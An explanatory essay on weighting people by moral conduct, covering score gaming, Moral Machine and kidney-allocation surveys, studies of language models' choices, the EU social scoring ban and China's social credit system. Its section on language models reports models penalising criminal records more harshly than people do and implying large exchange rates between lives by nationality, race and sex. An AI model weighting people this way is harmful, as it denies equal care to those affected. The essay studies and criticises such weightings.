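Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which job applicants described themselves as far more sincere and fair than people who took the same personality test only for research. The average applicant would have scored higher on fairness than about 80 per cent of the research group, assuming that the scores followed a bell curve.

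Alexander noticed that people could also game the Seattle committee's criteria. A man who wanted the committee to choose him, she wrote, should father a great many children, throw away all his money, and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease. The loophole in Israel's donor card was similar, since people could earn priority without becoming more likely to donate.

Gaming is worse than random error because it can reverse people's ranking. Suppose Ana's true conduct is 10 points above average and Ben's is 10 points below. Ben pays a consultant who teaches him to send warm messages and make small, public donations, which adds 25 points to his score. He now scores 15 above average and overtakes Ana. Shrinkage would bring the two estimates closer but leave Ben in front. The people most willing to fake kindness for a reward may also be less honest than average, so the score could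 favour the people it was meant to rank lowest.

Designers could rely on acts that are hard to fake, such as donating a kidney. But very few people do that, so it can't distinguish among the millions of decent people who haven't. Large gifts of money are also hard to fake, but they are much easier for the rich.

Keeping the formula secret would make it harder to game. But it would also weaken the argument from incentives, which depends on people knowing what kind of behaviour earns a reward. Ben would also find it hard to correct a mistake in his record if he wasn't allowed to know what the AI had counted.

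### What a far more capable AI could fix

Several of these problems result from a lack of information or skill. A far more capable AI could listen to a year of recordings as easily as a weekend's, apply the same standard to everybody, and notice when Ben's public warmth didn't match his private messages. If it correctly cleared 99.99 per cent of innocent people and still caught 95 per cent of cruel ones, only about 99 of the 9,599 people it flagged would be innocent. The conflict between calibration and equal errors would also shrink, because it disappears when a score is perfect.

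Even a more intelligent AI couldn't recover what Ben said to his sister in 1998 if nobody recorded or remembers it. The AI might make a good guess about what Ana would have done in Ben's circumstances, but better predictions don't settle whether she should lose credit for it, which is the question about moral luck again. They also don't settle whether Abigail is better than Chien-Ho, because that depends on how the virtues are ranked. A very capable AI might find arguments for a ranking that persuade everyone, but until it does, its comparisons will depend on a disputed ranking, however precisely it applies it.

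It would also need an enormous amount of private information, which people might not want to hand over. Suppose the AI lets them refuse and treats anyone without a record as average. Ben, whose record would earn him a below-average weight, would then gain by refusing, while Ana would gain by agreeing. Once the AI noticed that people who refused were worse than average, it would have a reason to lower their weights. People who were only slightly bad would then do better by agreeing, and those still refusing would look even worse as a group. Eventually almost everyone would have to let the AI watch them, including kind people who just wanted privacy, because refusing would be seen as evidence of bad conduct.

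## How people and language models weigh conduct when lives are at stake

An AI with a perfect record of what Ana and Ben had done would still need to decide how much weight to give it. Public opinion is one possible guide. Researchers have asked people whom they would save in hypothetical cases where a car cannot avoid killing someone or two patients need the same kidney. More recently, researchers have also given the kidney cases to language models.

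### The Moral Machine

The best-known cases come from the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016 and showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had up to five members, drawn from 20 characters including a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, by visitors from 233 countries and territories, in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

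The dilemmas came in sets of 13 and varied nine things, including the number of victims, their age, and whether pedestrians were crossing on a green light or a red one. The website chose the lights at random, so other differences between the groups should cancel out over millions of answers. This let Awad and colleagues estimate how much each feature changed a group's chances of being spared. The effect of age was 0.49, which means visitors spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time and the older group about 25 per cent.

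Visitors also tended to spare people who were crossing legally. They gave this less weight than saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, or the young over the old, but more weight than the victims' sex or fitness.

The preference fits the view that only responsibility for the present harm should count, since people who cross on a red light are partly responsible for being in the car's path. But their share of the responsibility for the harm is small, because they didn't cause the brakes to fail. Visitors knew nothing about how these people had behaved before stepping into the road, so we can't infer from the result whether visitors would spare Ana rather than Ben.

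The criminal is closer to Ben. When Awad and colleagues compared each character's chances of being spared with those of an ordinary adult, the criminal ranked below the dog and above the cat. This is weak evidence about how people weigh moral conduct, because visitors didn't know what the criminal had done. They could have been picturing a shoplifter or a murderer, and they may have wanted to protect future victims rather than punish past crimes. To generate dilemmas about "social value", Awad and colleagues put the criminal in the lowest category with the homeless person, though they said they didn't endorse this ranking. Visitors also generally preferred to spare executives over homeless people, which is hard to defend as a judgement about conduct.

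Awad and colleagues also sorted 130 countries into three groups with similar preferences. The groups differed a good deal over age and over pets, but they favoured law-abiding pedestrians to about the same extent. Individual countries did differ, however. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of those who crossed illegally, perhaps because they were used to seeing people break rules without punishment. A single worldwide penalty for crossing on red would therefore treat it as equally blameworthy in cities where everybody waits and in cities where hardly anyone does. (The visitors had also chosen to take part, so they don't represent their countries exactly.)

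### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine's dilemmas did not let visitors say that the car should ignore a difference between people. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made people seem to favour unequal treatment more than they do. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, asking about one difference between people at a time. About half had to choose which group to save, and 87.7 per cent of them chose women over men. The others could also choose to treat women and men equally, and 97.9 per cent did. Equal treatment was the most popular answer in this second group to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

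Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had probably helped the third option. The first two options described the car as killing somebody, while the third described it only as treating lives equally. One could just as accurately describe the third policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.

In a second study, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray used a more neutral third option, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent). But 53.1 per cent now wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. The margin of error is about 3 points, so this may not be a true majority, but people were clearly more divided over lawfulness than over the other features.

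Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. In these responses, the preference for high-status people disappeared, but the preference for law-abiding people stayed strong. Each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier answers, which may have influenced its final position, but the pattern was the same among people who had moved the slider in question.

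Many people who want a self-driving car to ignore pedestrians' identities still want it to consider what the pedestrians are doing. Germany's ethics commission similarly prohibited distinctions based on personal features but protected people who had not helped to create the risk.

Visitors had no slider for the criminal, so we don't know whether that penalty would have remained. Bigman and Gray point out that people forced to choose between black and white pedestrians might reveal a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that they wanted racist cars on the road. The criminal's low ranking could likewise reflect a prejudice that people wouldn't want a machine to act on.

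### Whether a kidney should go to the patient who didn't drink

Researchers can specify what a patient did and knew in a kidney case. In the first experiment in *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?* (Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024), 188 people read about a kidney that went to someone else instead of a patient because of the patient's heavy drinking, smoking, drug abuse or unhealthy diet. They rated the patient's responsibility for missing out from 1 to 5. The average rating was 0.79 points lower if the patient had given up the habit after the diagnosis.

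In the second experiment, 445 people decided which of two patients should get a kidney. Patient A had never had a habit that can harm the kidneys, such as drinking. Patient B had stopped, was unlikely to relapse, and would do just as well as A after a transplant. This removed the medical reason hospitals usually give for asking liver patients about drinking. Chan and colleagues varied only what the patients could have known about the risk to their kidneys. The answers for drinking were as follows:

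| What B knew about the risk | Give it to A | Decide at random | Give it to B | B's overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about it | 70% | 23.5% | 6.7% | 18% |
| Didn't know, but could easily have found out | 68% | 28% | 4% | 18% |
| Didn't know and couldn't easily have found out | 62% | 37% | 0.7% | 19% |

Most people gave the kidney to A even when B couldn't easily have known that drinking was a risk, but McMahan would not hold such a patient responsible. The last column gives B's chance of getting the kidney if one of these people were picked at random to decide. That chance hardly changes, because B's ignorance made more people want a random draw but also left almost nobody who would choose B outright.

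People were less sure that this was fair. When Chan and colleagues asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's drinking, the average answer in all three groups was close to the middle of the scale.

These choices show which patient people favour, but not by how much. A and B would benefit equally, so even the smallest extra weight would make people choose A. To measure the weight, researchers would have to increase B's benefit until people switched to B. If someone would rather give A 10 more years of life than give B 14, but would choose B if B would gain 16, they give A between 1.4 and 1.6 times B's weight. The Moral Machine's percentages have a similar limitation, since they measure how often a feature swayed a decision.

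### Drinking and crime

A patient with kidney disease may have drunk heavily and also committed a burglary. Someone who thinks only responsibility for the disease should count would consider the drinking, which may have caused it, and ignore the burglary. Someone who thinks kind people deserve more might consider the burglary and ignore the drinking, because a heavy drinker can be kind.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney transplants. Some cared about drinking and smoking because these habits might predict whether a patient would look after a new kidney. Others cared about blame, including one who said that past behaviour "should absolutely matter" if the patient had known the danger.

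Participants disagreed just as much about crime. Some would consider a record of serious violence. Others objected that it was medically irrelevant, that it was unfair to hold the past against a patient, or that using criminal records could worsen social biases.

Keswani and colleagues list three participants who would give patients lower priority because of past drinking or smoking, and seven who would do so because of other misconduct, such as crime. Only one participant is on both lists. The participant who thought that warnings should matter is on the first list but considered it unfair to use a criminal record. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each view is, but they suggest that people who blame drinkers and people who blame criminals may follow different principles. An AI that combined drinking and crime into one conduct score would represent neither group well.

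Four interview participants changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their reasons, which clicks on a website would not have recorded. Most thought AI could be useful in these decisions, but 17 of the 20 wanted people to use it cautiously and keep substantial control. One participant liked the idea that a computer could do the "cold math", so the person who followed its answer needn't feel guilty.

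### What language models choose

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, cases from three earlier studies of human choices. Newer models have replaced all nine, so the results may not hold for current models. In the main prompt, the researchers explained that there was one kidney and that the patient who didn't receive it would probably die within a year. They then described the two patients in a sentence each and asked the model to choose.

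The first test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, daily drinks before diagnosis, or number of dependent children. When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They disagreed more about dependent children, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour patients with fewer.

Dickerson and colleagues asked each model about every pair of patients 60 times. Among people, 17.31 per cent of answers went against the more popular choice. Eight of the models went against their own usual choice in between 0.24 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.19 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of answers. The models' percentages measure consistency, not agreement with people, so a model that always chose the patient most people would reject would score zero.

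The second test varied patients' age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). The 289 human participants generally prioritized age over drinking, but many of the models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, even when that meant choosing a 70-year-old with cancer in remission over a healthy 30-year-old.

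The order of priorities could also depend on how the researchers asked. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see their earlier answers, but age first when each question came in a fresh conversation, so neither model had one fixed weight for drinkers.

The third test is the most relevant to Ben, because some of its patients had committed serious crimes. The patients also differed in their child dependants, how much they drank and how many years they would gain. When one patient was better in every respect, usually over 90 per cent of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted, people were willing to let dependants or lighter drinking make up for a worse criminal record, but the models often did not.

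To see what such a refusal implies, imagine that a model deducts $c$ points for each serious crime and adds $d$ points for each dependant. A patient with one more crime and $n$ more dependants than the other should win if

$$nd > c.$$

If that patient always loses when $n$ is 2, $c$ must be at least $2d$, but it could be far larger. If the patient would lose no matter how many dependants there were, no finite penalty could describe the model's rule. A few test cases aren't enough to distinguish a heavy penalty from an absolute one. Either way, these models seem to have been harsher than people towards patients whose crimes had nothing to do with their illness.

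When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it much more often than any model did. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference. The view that everyone counts equally calls for a coin toss in a tie, so a model that behaves this way fits that view poorly.

### Exchange rates between lives

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure the size of such weights in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. They estimated the value of saving $N$ people from a group $X$ with a curve of the form

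$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

If two groups, $X$ and $Y$, have the same slope $a$, saving one person from $X$ is worth as much as saving this many people from $Y$:

$$N = e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}.$$

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Most attention went to nationality comparisons like this one, and we can't infer from them how much more a model would value Ana than Ben. Researchers could use the same method to measure that.

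The formula can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. If $b_X-b_Y$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 1, a life in $X$ is worth 1.6 lives in $Y$. If $a$ is instead 0.2, because the model's choices depend less on how many people are saved, a life in $X$ is worth 12 lives in $Y$. A large exchange rate could therefore mean that the model responds poorly to the number of lives at stake, rather than that it strongly favours one group.

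Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected to forced choices much as Bigman and Gray had in the case of the Moral Machine. In 2025 they found that much of GPT-4o's apparent favouritism went away when it could answer that it had no preference. That October, a pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium, repeated the original kind of test on newer models and reported large differences by race and sex in most of them, though xAI's Grok 4 Fast treated people almost equally. The same objection applies to these results, because the models also had to pick a side.

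### How a model can acquire a weight that nobody chose

Chan and colleagues say that their surveys don't prove that responsibility should affect who gets a kidney. If popular choices settled such questions, the Moral Machine results would also prove that executives' lives are worth more than homeless people's, a preference that its visitors dropped when they could set a slider. Chan and colleagues still think that people who care only about consequences should explain why so many others disagree with them. They add that hospitals that stray too far from local opinion may lose the public's trust. That risk is a reason to consult the public even if the public is wrong.

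A model trained on people's choices can learn to weigh factors as those people do, whether or not they weigh them correctly. Dickerson and colleagues showed this by taking four already trained models and fine-tuning them (training them further) on 3,960 decisions by 132 people about who should get a kidney. The examples contained only descriptions of patients and the choices people made, with no statement of how much drinking should matter. Before fine-tuning, the models chose the lighter drinker much less often than people did. Afterwards, they did so about as often as people.

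The accuracy of one of the models, Qwen-3-14B, in predicting new decisions by the same people rose from 58.03 to 76.67 per cent, where guessing would get about half right. It was worse at learning when people hesitate. After fine-tuning on data that included coin tosses, when the models predicted a toss, the person had usually made a firm choice. The models also missed more than three quarters of the actual coin tosses.

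A model can also give a common preference more influence than it had among the people who supplied it. In Chan's survey, 62 per cent of participants gave the kidney to A when B couldn't easily have known that drinking was a risk. If a randomly chosen participant had decided, B would still have had a 19 per cent chance of getting it. If every hospital used a model that always gave the most common answer, a patient like B would never get the kidney when a patient like A needed it.

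Designers could therefore have built a model that weights people by conduct without intending to. They can test for this by asking the model twice which of the same two patients should get a kidney, swapping only the patients' criminal records the second time. If it chooses the patient with the clean record both times, it is counting past crimes against people.

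## Who would set the weights, and what the law says about social scoring

If designers find that their model counts criminal records against patients, somebody has to decide whether it should. Anyone who made that decision for a powerful AI would control how much weight it gives other people, and could define good conduct to suit themselves.

Suppose 40 people in a town support the mayor and 60 oppose her. An AI is choosing between two budgets. The first gives each supporter a unit of welfare and the second gives each opponent a unit, so with equal weights the second scores higher, 60 to 40. The mayor then persuades the AI's designers that joining a protest is antisocial. All 60 opponents have joined one, so each of their weights falls from 1 to 0.6. The second budget now scores 36 to the first's 40, and the AI chooses the budget that benefits the mayor's supporters.

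More generally, if a share $m$ of the population keeps its full weight of 1, it outweighs everybody else once their weight falls below

$$\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

For the mayor's 40 per cent, that is about 0.67. A ruling group of 10 per cent would have to cut everyone else's weight to below 0.11, which would be much harder to present as a modest penalty for bad behaviour.

The mayor only needs to control the definition of moral behavior. She doesn't have to invent facts about her opponents, since they really did protest. Sun and Schwitzgebel could treat Martin Luther King as obviously a better man than Stalin, but in 1964 J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, publicly called King the most notorious liar in the country. An AI that took its conduct scores from the FBI's files would have given King a low weight at the height of the civil rights movement.

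### Courts, parole boards and honours

A defender can reply that societies already judge conduct. Courts punish people, parole boards decide which prisoners to release early, and governments give medals. Societies accept the risk of abuse in all three cases, so the defender can argue that they should accept it here too.

We let courts punish people largely because the courts' powers are limited. The law has to forbid an act before a court can punish someone for it. The prosecution has to prove that the defendant did it, the defendant can appeal, and the sentence is for that offence. A judge who sends someone to prison for assault doesn't also order doctors to give him worse care. The Nelson Mandela Rules, which the United Nations adopted in 2015, call for prisoners to get the same standard of health care as people outside.

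Parole boards look at character more broadly, which makes them a better precedent for a conduct score. But they decide only when and how a prisoner gets out. In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that before officials send a parolee back to prison, they must tell him what he is accused of, show him the evidence, let him give his side to a neutral panel, and give written reasons.

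Honours have few of these protections. In Britain, committees choose the recipients in private by rather vague standards, and someone who misses out cannot appeal. This is tolerable because Ben is no worse off for not having a medal. A general weight for moral conduct would rest on equally vague standards, but it could determine who gets a liver transplant.

Real penalties sometimes affect parts of life unrelated to the offence. Many countries stop prisoners from voting, which gives them a weight of zero in elections. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's ban because it applied automatically to convicted prisoners, whatever they had done. A defender of conduct weights could cite voting bans as a precedent, but such bans are one of the most disputed parts of criminal punishment.

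### The European Union's ban on social scoring

European law turns two of these limits into a prohibition. Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to worse treatment of either of these kinds:

- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from
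- treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour.

A scoring system can break the law either by imposing disproportionate penalties or by penalizing people in one setting for how they behaved in an unrelated one. Making every penalty proportionate is therefore not enough, though defenders of the view that people should get what they deserve might hope it would be. Suppose a hospital's AI gives Ben slightly lower priority for painkillers because he has treated his colleagues cruelly for years. Even if the penalty is proportionate to his cruelty, the system would probably still break the law because the data come from his workplace.

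The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets the ban on social scoring, though they don't bind the courts. On its reading, the ban covers companies as well as governments. A hospital couldn't avoid it by buying the score from somebody else, or by having a doctor confirm a decision in which the AI's output had played a sufficiently important part. Worse treatment doesn't have to cause any particular harm, so a hospital that used people's records only to break ties could still be in breach.

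The European Commission also says the ban may cover rewards, such as priority for housing, because preferring some people means treating others less favourably. A designer who gave Ana a bonus and left Ben's weight at 1 would therefore be no safer legally than one who penalised him.

In one of the Commission's examples of a banned system, a town scores how trustworthy its residents are and takes benefits away from those with low scores. The score counts late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day and too little volunteering. In another, a government rates citizens on their purchases, online activity and social life, and people with low ratings struggle to travel, rent a flat or find a job. If regulators investigate, the companies or agencies responsible have to show that their scoring is legitimate.

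The Commission accepts that scoring can help to "steer good behaviour" and can be permissible when it serves a specific lawful purpose, uses relevant data and has proportionate effects. The table applies the Commission's reasoning to some cases. The first, fourth and fifth are not the Commission's own examples, so those answers are only an interpretation of its guidelines.

| What the AI does | Is it banned? | Why |
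|---|---|---|
| Gives Ben less priority for a painkiller because he is cruel at work | Probably | The data come from an unrelated context |
| Stops benefits for people who return library books late | Yes | The penalty is unrelated and excessive |
| Raises a driver's insurance premium for speeding | No, if the rise is proportionate | Speeding makes accidents more likely |
| Treats Ana first because Ben's firework burned them both | Probably not | The AI considers one incident, which caused the injuries |
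| Gives registered organ donors a few extra points for a transplant | Probably not | The record and the reward both concern organs |
| Gives shoppers who rarely return goods faster refunds | No | Other customers can still use the ordinary process |

The law therefore allows most of what the liability view proposes, as well as narrow incentives, but it rules out the all-purpose score that the merit view would need.

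One practice the Commission considers lawful comes uncomfortably close to weighting people in need by their conduct. An AI may use data on how refugees behaved in a camp, such as whether they followed the rules, in resettlement decisions, provided the procedure is lawful and the treatment proportionate. The Commission considers this data relevant, but a refugee who argued with the guards may need a safe home just as much as one who didn't.

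A neighbouring rule, Article 5(1)(d), bans AI systems that assess someone's risk of committing a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The Act's reason is that people should be judged on what they actually do. An AI system could lawfully identify the car full of would-be terrorists in Cooper's example from evidence of their plot, but not from their personalities alone.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

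In July 2026 the EU made its first substantial amendment to the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the wording of the social scoring ban. The amendment added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that these bans took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Breaking the social scoring ban carries the same maximum fine.

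The amendment could still affect people whom an AI scores lawfully. Credit-scoring systems, for example, usually fall outside the ban but count as "high-risk", so they are subject to duties such as human oversight. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed those duties for many systems, including ones that assess credit.

Enforcement has barely begun. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that regulators could enforce the ban from August 2025 but had announced no action under it. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, supervises this ban and several others. Its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) reported that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices.

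Denmark's welfare authority uses algorithms to pick out people for fraud investigations. Amnesty International argues that these tools break the EU's rules on social scoring (Computer Weekly, *Denmark's AI-powered welfare system fuels mass surveillance*). The authority has repeatedly denied this (Werner, 2024, *Denmark's Automated Welfare System Under Fire for Surveillance and Discrimination*). On the Commission's reading, an agency may check for fraud using information relevant to the benefit, but not using a spouse's nationality or someone's behaviour on social media, so whether the Danish system is legal would largely depend on which data its algorithms use.

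Older laws have stopped some systems. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a Dutch tax authority database of suspected fraudsters, which drew on information from other public bodies and third parties. The Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority had no legal basis for it. The European Commission's guidelines note that Poland abandoned a system for scoring unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional. The Dutch wanted to catch fraud and the Poles wanted to ration help, not to measure virtue. Aims like these are more likely to lead to a conduct score than a plan to reward kind people is.

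Outside Europe, the broadest statement is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states, including China, adopted in November 2021. It says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Unlike the EU's rule, it has no list of conditions, but it doesn't define social scoring and has no legal force.

### China's social credit system

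Many people outside China wrongly believe that the Chinese government gives every citizen a single score. Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who translates Chinese legal documents, and the researcher Vincent Brussee have spent years correcting this mistake. It probably came from mixing up government blacklists, local experiments with points, and Sesame Credit, a private score run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

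The State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the social credit system in 2014. It covered the honesty of officials, businesses, individuals and courts. Agencies were to share records and penalize those who broke the rules. Much of the system concerns companies, such as whether they sell unsafe food or pay their taxes.

The best-known blacklist names people who have failed to obey a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt. They can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, stay in expensive hotels or send their children to costly private schools. The list is far narrower than a score for moral goodness, because the penalties begin with a court's decision about a specific obligation and people can get off the list by meeting it. But the rule about schools also hurts debtors' children, who aren't responsible for the debt.

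Some local governments went much further. In Rongcheng, in Shandong province, each resident started with 1,000 points. Simina Mistreanu reported in *Foreign Policy* in 2018 that a traffic ticket cost five points and a city award for something like heroism earned 30. High scorers got cheaper heating and better loan terms. One neighbourhood added its own penalties, including one for illegally spreading religion. This is the mayor's trick on a small scale, since whoever wrote the neighbourhood's list could treat unauthorised worship as bad conduct.

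The central government has since restricted these experiments. In 2020 it told agencies to penalise only conduct identified in laws, regulations or central policy documents, and to keep penalties proportionate to the conduct. Rongcheng then let residents opt out of scoring and dropped some disputed criteria. In March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council issued 23 measures for the system, and a further plan that year made it easier for people to clear their records. The plan classed breaches as minor, ordinary or serious, and limited the publication of serious breaches to three years.

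These reforms bring the system closer to the limits that courts observe. But they don't fully resolve the political objection, because the Party still writes the central policy documents that define what counts as a breach.

#### Effects and misuse

Nobody has good evidence that social credit makes people kinder. According to official figures, by the end of 2018 the authorities had refused 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy train tickets, and 3.5 million people on the court blacklist had met their obligations. Some of those people would have paid anyway, and the figures include no comparison group to show how many. Even if the blacklist caused every payment, that would show only that people will pay their debts to be allowed to travel again.

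In a 2018 survey of 2,209 Chinese internet users, the political scientist Genia Kostka found that about 80 per cent approved of social credit. She and Lukas Antoine later reported that many respondents said they had changed their behaviour because of it, for instance in what they shared online. The change could reflect greater honesty or greater caution. In a separate experiment, Kostka, Xu Xu and Xun Cao found that Chinese students supported social credit less after learning how the government could use it for repression.

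Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, could not buy a plane ticket home from a work trip because he had been blacklisted. A court had ordered him to apologise to someone and judged his apology insincere. His blacklisting therefore depended on a judgement about his motive, which is harder to check than an unpaid debt.

The clearest case of political misuse involved a different rating system, the health codes China used during the Covid pandemic. People's phones showed a green, yellow or red code, and those with red codes couldn't move around freely. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their savings. Some of them had been travelling to the city to protest. The city later punished five officials. The codes had a reasonable purpose, but once they controlled everybody's movements, a few officials could use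 them against protesters.

### What AI developers' rules say

AI companies have a similar power over their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company's models don't choose which instructions to follow by asking what would be good for society. OpenAI says that if it trained them to do that using its own views, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about instructions, not painkillers, but the worry applies even more strongly to a company that ranked its users by goodness.

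The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists assuming the best intentions from users as a default in the first version. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models under a later version should uphold fairness and not facilitate illicit behaviour. Upholding fairness means considering relevant context, ignoring irrelevant context and applying consistent standards. This is very close to Mill's definition of impartiality, and likewise leaves open whether Ben's past cruelty is relevant to his request for help.

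Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's constitution* contains Anthropic's rules for Claude, including the case of the man who wants a knife to kill his sister. It tells Claude to refuse him, and asks Claude to weigh the interests of the people it affects as well as those of the person it is talking to. When a life is at risk, Claude should also direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business deploying it has said.

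Neither company's rules address whether a person's moral record should change how much that person's welfare counts. The natural reading is that it shouldn't, since neither document contains an instruction to discount anyone. But the rules don't prohibit weighting people by moral record either, and a model can learn to do so from its training data without any written rule.

An AI doesn't need these weights to refuse a harmful request, since it should refuse the same request from Ana. Suppose Ben asks how to get into his sister's flat to hurt her, and then says he has chest pains. The AI should refuse to help him get into the flat, but help him with the chest pains as quickly as it would help anyone. If it answered more slowly because of his first message, it would be giving him less weight.

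The distinction is harder to maintain when an AI remembers earlier conversations. It may be sensible for the AI to stay wary of Ben for a while when he asks about locks. But if it still treats him with suspicion because of that request five years later, when he asks about a tax form, its memory has become a conduct record. A company can also close the account of someone who misuses its product, and this penalty is confined to that product as long as the person can still use other companies' services.

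Publishing the rules lets people criticise them, but doesn't give people a say in them. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, as reported in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, points out that Anthropic's document addresses Claude first, and argues that it underplays the effects on individuals and humanity. Neither company's rules provide for a neutral panel, like the one at a parole hearing, that can overrule the company.

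### When there is nobody else to appeal to

If a hospital wrongly turns Ben away, he can try another one. Suppose three hospitals each wrongly refuse one patient in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three would wrongly refuse only one patient in a thousand. If they all use the same AI, all three would wrongly refuse one patient in ten, because they would make the same mistakes.

A very powerful AI could also run the body that hears appeals, or advise the judges and journalists who might expose its errors. A review by a copy of the same AI would add little. Ben needs a reviewer who can see the evidence and change the result, and who doesn't depend on the AI for an opinion of him.

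Errors about morality are harder to correct than errors about facts. In 1952 an English court convicted the computer scientist Alan Turing of having sex with a man. Parliament partly decriminalised such acts in 1967, after years of argument and campaigning. If an AI had defined good conduct by the law of 1952 and given gay men and their supporters less influence, it would have weakened the people most likely to show that the definition was wrong.

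This could become permanent for the town's 60 protesters. If the AI lets people vote on restoring everyone's weight to 1 but counts the votes by weight, the protesters lose by 36 to 40. A majority could be outvoted this way forever without anyone breaking the rules. Conduct weights should therefore never apply to decisions about the weights themselves. This is also why Yudkowsky wanted to count everyone when working out what humanity would want from an AI.

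Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to help anyone gain extreme power illegitimately. The constitution's tests of legitimacy include whether people gained the power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the people who hold it act openly. A secret conduct score that nobody could vote to change would do badly on all of these tests.

### Expiry, minimum weights and narrow scope

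Safeguards could make conduct weights less dangerous, but the obvious versions have gaps.

One is to let old misconduct fade. Suppose Ben's cruelty lowers his weight by 0.4 at first, and the penalty halves every five years. After $t$ years, his weight is

$$w = 1 - 0.4\times 2^{-t/5}.$$

After twenty years, Ben's weight is 0.975. That hardly matters if he needs a dose more than Ana does, but he still loses to her whenever their needs are equal. Ending the penalty completely on a fixed date works better. Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 does something similar by letting people treat most convictions as "spent" after a set time. With an AI, deleting the record may not be enough, because a model trained on it could keep penalizing Ben.

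A minimum weight limits how little anyone can count. If nobody's weight can be below 0.9 or above 1, Ben gets the dose whenever he would gain at least 12 per cent more from it than Ana. The minimum also protects against the mayor, since her supporters would have to make up more than 47 per cent of the town to outweigh everybody else. But even with a minimum of 0.99, Ben's lower weight would lose him the dose if he and Ana would gain equally from it.

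Guaranteeing him a minimum chance would protect him better. If he and Ana tied for each of ten doses, and a lottery gave him one chance in three each time, he would have a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one. Defenders of equal treatment would still ask why he shouldn't have one chance in two.

The third safeguard is to use a record only for the kind of decision it came from, as the EU's first condition requires. Israel's priority for organ donors already works this way, since the reward applies only to transplants. A later government could widen the list, so it helps if the AI never holds the other records, such as Ben's messages to his colleagues, which it could then use against him.

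Appeals need special care when a decision can't be undone. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them, including how a system produces a score. That information would help Ben challenge a loan refusal, which a bank can reverse, but it would be little use to him after a surgeon had given the liver he needed to someone else. For decisions like that, he would have to be able to contest his record before he needed the organ, and the AI would have to ignore the disputed part until someone independent had ruled on it.
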